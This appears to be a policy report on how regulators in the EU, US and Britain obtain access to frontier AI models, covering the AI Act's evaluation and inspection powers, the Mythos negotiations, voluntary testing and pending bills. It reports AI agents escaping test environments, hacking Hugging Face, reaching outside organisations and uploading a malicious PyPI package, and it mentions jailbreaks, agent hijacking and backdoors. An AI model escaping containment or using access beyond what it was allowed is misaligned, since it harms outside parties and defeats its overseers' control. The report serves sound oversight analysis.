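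### Access to weights, code and infrastructure

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, is much more specific. When the Commission asks for access, it must issue a decision that states the technical means, the components and the time limit. The access may include:

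- an API
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using it.

The provider must not hamper the evaluation with technical restrictions, and the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Without these rules, a reluctant lab could grant access too slow to be useful. At one reply a minute, a test with 100,000 prompts would take more than two months.

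The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A lab that could read the evaluators' prompts might work out what worried them and train the model to pass. The measure has much the same purpose as the ban on telling a nuclear plant's staff that an inspector has arrived. But without those logs, the lab might not notice someone copying the weights through an evaluator's account.

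Access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ...". The European wording covers even access that only a few employees have, whereas the US nuclear rule refers to "regular" employees.

In other respects the nuclear rule is stronger. An NRC inspector has employee-level access every day without asking for it. The AI Office gets such access only for a particular evaluation, if a decision grants it, and to the extent that suits the evaluation's objectives. The nuclear rule also applies to a place, so the inspector can watch people work, whereas the EU regulation applies to a model and does not let evaluators enter the lab. The regulation's "access to the infrastructure" probably means a login rather than a visit to a data centre.

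The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can draw on a standing list, choose members of the scientific panel directly or use its ordinary purchasing procedure. When judging independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, as well as any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models already work with the labs, so an organisation such as METR might struggle to qualify. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. A provider can object that an expert doesn't meet the criteria but can't veto the appointment.

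In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement.

A provider might challenge parts of this regulation in court. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A company ordered to hold back a model could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's sale and that an interim order only does so earlier. The demand for weights is easier to defend, since "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase and source code is only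 one example.

### What happens if a provider refuses

If a lab with a model on the European market refuses to let evaluators examine the weights, the Commission can open proceedings and send the lab its preliminary findings. The lab then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers can normally read the Commission's whole file, unredacted, if they agree not to pass on what they read. After that, the Commission can impose a fine, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

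A lab that refuses access can keep selling the model unless the Commission takes a further step. Under US drug law, refusing an inspection makes the product unlawful to sell, without any finding about its quality. Under the AI Act, the Commission must separately decide that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate, and then request it under Article 93. A provider that ignores the request faces another fine, with the same ceiling. Interim measures would be quicker, but a refusal alone might not justify them. The refusal would be an infringement, but the Commission would also need to show an urgent risk of serious damage, which may be difficult without access to the model.

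The fine is one-off, so the maximum is the same whether a refusal lasts a week or a year. The Commission must consider duration when setting the amount, so a longer refusal may bring a larger fine, up to that maximum. It could perhaps also make a new request and impose a second fine, but each round would take months.

A daily penalty would solve this problem, but the Act does not appear to allow one against providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" once, in a sentence about how to calculate the amount. The implementing regulation mentions such payments only in its rules on time limits, which give the Commission five years to impose a penalty, or up to ten if it keeps investigating. None of these passages authorises the Commission to impose a periodic penalty, and an implementing regulation can't create that power, because it can only work out the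 details of powers the Act already grants. The drafters may have left the power out by mistake.

### A right of entry for AI systems

The omission is more striking because the legislature did provide for daily penalties, and for a right of entry, when it amended the rules on AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 75a to the Act. During an inspection under this article, AI Office officials may:

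- enter a company's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine books, data and other relevant material, whatever medium holds them
- copy what they find
- ask staff or representatives for explanations, spoken or written, and record the answers
- seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires.

The AI Office's power to question staff is more explicit than anything in the inspection section of US drug law. The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, although the articles on general-purpose models do not provide for such an order.

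Article 75a does not require the AI Office to give a company advance notice of an inspection. The Office must inform the national authority beforehand. It must also notify the company when it opens a formal investigation, but it may inspect before opening one. When the inspectors arrive, they must explain the subject and purpose of the visit.

If the company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, calling in the police where appropriate. In countries that require a judge's permission for such an inspection, the AI Office has to apply for it. The judge checks that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement. But the judge can't demand the case file or decide that the inspection is unnecessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

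Under Article 75c, a company that defies an inspection decision faces the higher tier of fines, 3 percent or €15 million. On top of the fine, the article allows a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company submits, the same rate as in the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. Article 75a, added by the same amendment, requires inspectors to tell the company about the lower tier in Article 99(5), 1 percent or €7.5 million, so a company that read only Article 75a might underestimate the penalty for refusing.

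### The limits of the right of entry

The right of entry covers only the systems listed in *Article 75*. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. A lab's own chatbot would normally be covered. If another company built a chatbot on the lab's model, national authorities would supervise it instead, unless it was part of such a platform or search engine. The list also leaves out some systems for regulated products, critical infrastructure, police, border control, banks and courts.

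The restriction to premises in the EU matters because several leading labs have their headquarters in California. An inspector could enter a lab's office in Dublin but not the building in San Francisco where its engineers train the models. Article 75a lets inspectors examine data "irrespective of the medium", so they could argue that this includes files on American servers that the Dublin staff can open. A court might not agree, and a lab could reduce the risk of exposing those files by giving its European staff access to very few of them.

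The inspections can also cover only rules that already apply. The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. For now, inspectors can mainly check for prohibited practices and for compliance with transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content. These rules have little to do with whether a model can break into computer networks.

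Articles 75 and 75a don't settle whether an inspection of a system can extend to the model inside it. There are good arguments that it can, at least in part. Inspectors may examine any material relevant to their tasks, and some rules for systems can't be checked without looking at the model. Since December 2, 2026, for example, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The possible safeguards listed in the recitals, which explain the law, include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. To check whether the provider had done either, an inspector would need to see how it had trained the model. Information from an inspection may be used for any purpose of the Act, so it could also support a case under the rules for models.

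However, the AI Office can only order companies to give access to "their AI systems", and access to models has a separate procedure in Article 92 with its own conditions. The recitals also forbid the office to use a more general inspection power to avoid the limits on a specific one. That passage concerns powers over systems, but a court might apply the same reasoning to models. An inspector could therefore probably read the safety tests of the model inside a chatbot, but not use the visit to obtain the weights of an unreleased model that the chatbot doesn't use.

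National authorities have a narrower way to get information about the model underlying an AI system. If one of them can't finish investigating a high-risk system without that information, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Under Article 75, the AI Office must then give the authority whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems listed in Article 75 |
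|---|---|---|
| Documents and answers | Yes | Yes |
| Technical access | Up to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | Access to the system and explanations of it |
| Entry, sealing and questioning of staff | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Order to keep evidence | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for defying a decision | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalty | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

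The AI Office has no right of entry in the cases where its technical access is deepest. It has that right only in other cases, where its technical access is less clearly defined.

### The first requests for information

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of requests.

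One set, on security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, both over networks and physically. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they dealt with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

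The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. It targeted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Some later coverage conflated the two sets and gave the impression that more than 30 companies had to explain how they managed systemic risk.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and warns that they were not as simple as the title suggested. The title is confusing because the Act uses the same term for AI systems, where a company does not have to answer a simple request, though any reply must be correct and not misleading. Only a request "by decision" compels an answer.

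Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and under Article 101 the Commission can fine it for failing to comply. A model provider that received one of these letters under Article 91 therefore had to answer it, whatever its title. Euractiv reports that replies are legally required, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not answer the first. A company fined after the first letter could argue that the title had led it to think a reply was voluntary, which would make negligence harder to show.

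In October Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These match the topics from August, so the speech may have referred to the same letters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients and reports that the AI Office wrote to them because it had decided that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The office was able to follow voluntary disclosure with a legal demand.

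### The dispute over models that escape during testing

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree.

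The argument that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models rests on its definitions. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, while for AI systems it also applies to "putting into service". Zhang Ying's legal analysis in Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), develops the argument. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. These definitions suggest that the duties to test a model, secure it and report serious incidents begin only with release, so an unreleased model could attack another company without its developer breaching any of them.

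Zhang regards this as a structural gap in a law written for finished products. Some US state laws apply earlier. Illinois's law, for instance, covers development, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

One argument that the AI Act covers models before release is that some of its duties would make little sense otherwise. The European Commission says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. On this view, the Act applies when a company that already sells such models tests its next one. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, which suggests that the company thought the Act might apply,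 though a company may notify a regulator out of caution without conceding that it had to.

Sceptics of the Act's reach can answer that a duty to notify the Commission about a model in development doesn't mean that every other duty begins at the same time. And Article 55's reference to development may cover only models that later reach the market, since only then is there a provider for the duty to bind. Given the definitions, the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about a model that a lab never intends to release. Their case is weaker for a model that the lab was testing for release, or for a new version of one already on sale.

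The AI Office did not need to resolve the dispute before sending its requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the European market, and the office can ask how they secure and monitor those. The answers may reveal much about how the companies run their tests in general. The dispute would matter much more if the Commission wanted to evaluate the escaped model itself, or to fine a company for letting it escape. A lab that refused access could then argue in court that the Act did not cover the model, and the case might take years to resolve.

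### Staff and enforcement so far

The AI Office needs staff who can carry out evaluations, as well as the legal power to demand access. Christoph cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. The study recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus added to the workload by giving the office exclusive responsibility for more AI systems. The Omnibus's recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leave the funding to the EU's budget negotiations.

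Outside experts can fill part of the gap, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser who will support its testing of models. The Office can also recover enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, though the articles on general-purpose models have no equivalent. To get information from inside the labs, it has opened a secure tool for people who work with providers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office decides how to follow up these reports, whereas a miner's complaint can oblige MSHA to inspect at once.

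The European Commission calls the AI Office's technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and expects to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Talks need fewer staff than evaluations, and companies may be more open in them than in a legal dispute. But the office learns only what companies choose to tell it, unless they expect a formal demand to follow.

Public accounts of the AI Office's first four months describe requests for information, but no model evaluations under Article 92 and no fines under Article 101. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies yet knows how a provider would respond to a decision demanding its weights.

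## What access do governments get where entry is not a legal right?

In the United States and Britain, officials examine frontier models mainly because the labs agree to it. Even in the EU, where the AI Office has been able to compel access since August 2026, the cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's most powerful hacking model. It waited five months for that model and about a week for OpenAI's newest one.

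### The negotiations over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, describing it as better than most people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it let only selected organisations use a preview, to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The first group consisted mainly of US companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

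The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and by mid-May had met the company four or five times without getting it. Anthropic also declined an invitation to a hearing in the European Parliament, citing short notice. European politicians objected that a private company and a foreign government were deciding which dangers Europe could prepare for. Banks were among the most worried, because many of them run on ageing software and the top American banks could already test their systems against Mythos.

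There were security reasons for restricting the model. A thief could use it to find the same flaws in a bank's systems as the bank's defenders, and each new user added a risk that access would leak. The White House also opposed wider access at the time on security grounds. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, with as little risk of leaks and bureaucracy as possible. He considered the AI Office "an unknown quantity", while Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record. A new regulator will struggle to get access on this basis, because it needs access to build a record.

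People disagree about how much the delay endangered Europe. At the hearing Anthropic missed, Hans de Vries, a former member of the cybersecurity agency's management board, said companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to patch their own flaws. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also reports a Commission spokesperson's warning that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

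Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May. The following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) reports that the Commission publicly confirmed only "productive meetings" about possible access.

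ENISA still could not use the model because the EU first had to set up a way to use it with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that agreeing on terms for secure access was now the priority. Part of the delay was therefore on the European side, and even with a legal right to the model, the EU would still have needed somewhere safe to run it.

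### The US export directive

On June 12 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version of the same model that had more safeguards and was sold to the public. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

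The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood the concern to be that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

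The US government restored trusted partners' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The next day, the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had still not led to "effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

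For those eighteen days, Anthropic was willing to admit ENISA but could not, because the US government had forbidden it. A European right of access would have met the same obstacle. If the AI Office had ordered Anthropic to provide access to the model while the US government ordered it to keep foreigners out, the company would have had to disobey one of them. It would probably have obeyed the US government, since its headquarters and most of its leaders are in the United States.

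The directive accounts for only part of the delay. It was in force for 18 of the roughly 102 days between Anthropic's offer and September 10, when the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that even after June 30, the model remained available only to approved US organisations. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the two sides argued for months over the nature and scope of the access. Neither side has published enough to show how much of the remaining delay was due to each cause.

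### What ENISA received

Anthropic limited ENISA to defensive use of the model. Those terms let the agency look for weaknesses in European systems, much as a bank in Project Glasswing can. It is less clear that the agency may investigate how Anthropic built or guards the model, which is what an inspector would want to know.

ENISA also received Mythos 5 rather than the latest version, although by September Anthropic had Mythos 5.1, which has a different set of safeguards. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The same model can refuse a request in one configuration and carry it out in another, so a reassuring result would mean little to anyone who did not know which safeguards were switched on.

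The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. ENISA had spent the summer negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic's trouble containing the model gave the agency a stronger reason to examine it, but also supported the company's caution about who else should run it.

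### Why GPT-6 Astra took a week

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with a warning about its hacking abilities, and ENISA had access within about a week. The company had already offered EU authorities GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had also received the later GPT-5.6-Cyber before Astra. By September, OpenAI and the agency had presumably settled most of the practical questions.

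OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be generous. It made its first offer while European politicians were criticising its main rival. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, used the occasion to argue that labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

However, Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI gave up little by letting one more organisation use it, whereas Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available. A fairer comparison would be how quickly OpenAI gave ENISA a dangerous model it had decided not to sell, but there is no public record of that.

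Anthropic may not have given access to Mythos purely out of goodwill. It handed over the model less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and the Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary. The Commission has not disclosed whether this pressure led to the agreement. If it did, the legal power helped before anyone had used it, just as most drug factories admit inspectors without a dispute.

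### The British and American testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have no statutory power to demand access to a model, so they depend on agreements with the labs. The British institute is a research body within the government that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce and took its present name in June 2025. The American agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

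In practice, the labs have given both institutes considerable access. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. The testers found two new security flaws that, combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against help with biological weapons and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. For this work OpenAI gave it access that no customer gets, including to versions of models without the usual refusals.

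Anthropic has similar arrangements. Before the company launched Fable 5, its staff worked with the US government, the British institute and several private groups to try to break the model's safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

Voluntary testing works well because both sides want it. A lab gets expert help in finding flaws that would embarrass it after release, and it can fix them without a fine. Government staff learn how frontier models behave, which would be hard to learn from documents. Nobody has to argue over the wording of a statute, so work can begin as soon as the lab has something to test. A regulator with legal powers but no experience might get less from its first inspection than the British institute gets from an ordinary week of voluntary testing.

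The lab decides which version the testers see, when and for how long. It can release a model before they have finished, and they cannot require it to hand over the weights or records of how staff use a model internally, or to allow a visit. Past cooperation doesn't guarantee access to the next model. The British institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test Mythos, but an insider told Techzine that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

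The institutes' most valuable access is also the easiest to lose. A lab has a reason to invite testers who look for jailbreaks, because their results help it improve its product, but it has less reason to invite officials who might conclude that it should not have trained the model.

The US government can pressure a lab in other ways, as the June directive showed. Executive Order 14409 lets it review frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Export controls let it remove a model from the world market in an afternoon. It has few powers between these two, such as a right to inspect a lab's evidence before deciding whether to act.

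Both the company and its critics in Congress objected to this. The five senators asked the administration what notice a developer would get, and what chance it would have to present technical evidence and to appeal. They argued that a rigorous and predictable review "requires a statutory framework". In June, Anthropic complied with the directive but called for a transparent process, set by statute, under which the government could block unsafe models.

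The September accord between President Trump and the technology companies did not give the government a legal right of entry. Each company promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord's text allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute had asked for legislation two weeks earlier. In their letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the groups welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but objected that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

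### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed of the state laws. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it
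- publish a report on each new frontier model when it deploys the model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also forbids developers from punishing employees in certain safety roles for reporting a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

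The summaries of internal risk are unusual because they cover models that the public may never see, but the developer writes them. If a lab concluded that its unreleased hacking model posed no catastrophic risk, the office would receive that conclusion without the test results behind it. The developer can also redact trade secrets from what it publishes, though it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

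New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought it close to the Californian law, with some differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

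Neither law gives officials a right of entry. A California official who doubted a lab's report could ask questions, and the attorney general could sue and seek documents through the court, but nobody could visit the lab to check the report against its engineers' work. A $1 million fine also would not trouble a large lab. However, the laws make false statements riskier, and the incident reports they require may give officials grounds to investigate.

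In September 2026, the legislators behind the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the leading labs to agree among themselves to slow development until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Although these are the strongest state laws, the legislators still had to ask the companies to agree to limit the pace of development.

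No federal statute has displaced these laws. President Trump issued an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI, and Sen. Brian Schatz's office announced a bill to repeal it. Congress could override the state laws, but an executive order can't do so by itself. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a House draft from June would override state laws on AI development for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft came from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating federal powers, officials would know less about the labs than they do now.

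### Federal bills that would compel access

The strongest published access clause is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. On request, a developer would have to hand over materials the programme needs, which may include the model's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training.

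A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model and would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day. Like the adulteration rule in US drug law, the ban would not require proof of danger. Because the fine has no maximum, a large company could not be sure how much refusing would cost.

The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not stop a lab from using a model internally. The duty to hand over materials also covers unreleased models, because it applies to anyone who designs or owns such a system for use in commerce, and the definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. Officials who heard about an unreleased hacking model could demand its weights and have the lab fined for refusing, but the lab's engineers could keep using the model in the meantime.

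The bill would let officials demand materials from a lab, but not enter it, question its staff or order it to preserve its logs. It does not specify who imposes the fine, how a company can contest a request or how the department must guard the weights it receives. A company could also dispute whether a particular item was "necessary" to the programme. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

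In July 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, proposed the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would make access automatic. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Officials would not have to find out about a model and request it, but the 21-day rule would not cover a model that a lab never released. The bill's text (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) defines frontier models by what they can do, or could do after modification, instead of by computing power. That definition would cover a small but dangerous model, though it gives developers more room to argue that theirs is not covered.

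In September Warner and Brian Schatz, another Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schatz promised "enforceable safety and security standards" for the most advanced AI. Mills reports that the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set those standards, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Because that figure is a maximum, unlike the minimum in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the effect on a large lab would depend heavily on how the board counted violations. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by October 8.

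The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, relies more on private auditors. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes how the largest developers would publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official. The bill provides for an annual report to Congress on whether the auditors are independent of the AI industry.

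The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, however, cover what the Hawley-Blumenthal ban leaves out. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Evidence would be hard to get for a model that nobody outside the lab has used, because the Secretary would depend largely on auditors, whistleblowers and the developer's own reports.

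*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September that would let Washington block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. On November 19, three House members from both parties published an outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

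### Britain's position

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

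On November 30 Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. A practical argument for seeking international agreement first is that the leading labs are mostly American, and neither a British nor a European law could have overridden the June export directive.

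Waiting for an international agreement leaves the AI Security Institute without legal powers, including over labs with offices in London. The agreement would bind governments rather than companies, so Parliament would still have to pass a law before British officials could enter a lab that refused them.

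## What would an inspector of an AI lab need to see?

An inspector of an AI lab would need to see the model and the records of how staff trained, tested and used it, which may be on servers in another country. Walking through a drug factory can reveal a dirty floor or a leaking machine, but an inspector walking through an AI lab would see only people typing. Engineers can copy a model, or change its behaviour by editing its instructions or switching off a filter, without visibly changing anything in the office.

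The inspector also has to know which model to examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a lab has many models at once, including versions saved during training, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit could find that the best-known model is well controlled and miss a more dangerous one. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that using a model internally produces none of the outward signals that a release does.

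Inspectors need a list of every model in use at the lab and of what each can reach, such as company code, customer data or the internet. They can check the list against records of what the lab's chips were doing. If the chips were used for a month-long training run that produced no model on the list, the lab needs to explain the discrepancy. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it technically difficult to do well.

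Some labs have voluntarily shown outsiders some of what an inspector would need to see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. But any of them could have dropped out without the public finding out, and METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged.

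### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously by only sending it prompts and reading its replies. There are too many possible prompts to try, and this method had proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

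Researchers have since tried to specify what further access would add. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The table adapts their scheme, starting with the access any customer has.

| Access | What inspectors can do | What they can establish | What could leak |
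|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send prompts to the released product | Whether the product fails in obvious ways with its safeguards on | Little that customers can't already get |
| Black-box, before release | Send prompts to versions without filters or training to refuse, and read the model's raw reasoning | Whether a poor score reflects inability or refusal; roughly how dangerous the model would be without safeguards | A model willing to help with an attack |
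| Grey-box | See the probability of each word and some internal activity; fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data | Abilities that prompts alone don't bring out; better estimates of how often the model misbehaves | Details of the model's design; ways to remove its safeguards |
| White-box | Examine and alter all the internal activity; retrain the model with goals of their choosing | Hidden behaviour that the other methods miss | Possibly the weights themselves |

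OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it writes to work through a problem before it answers. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

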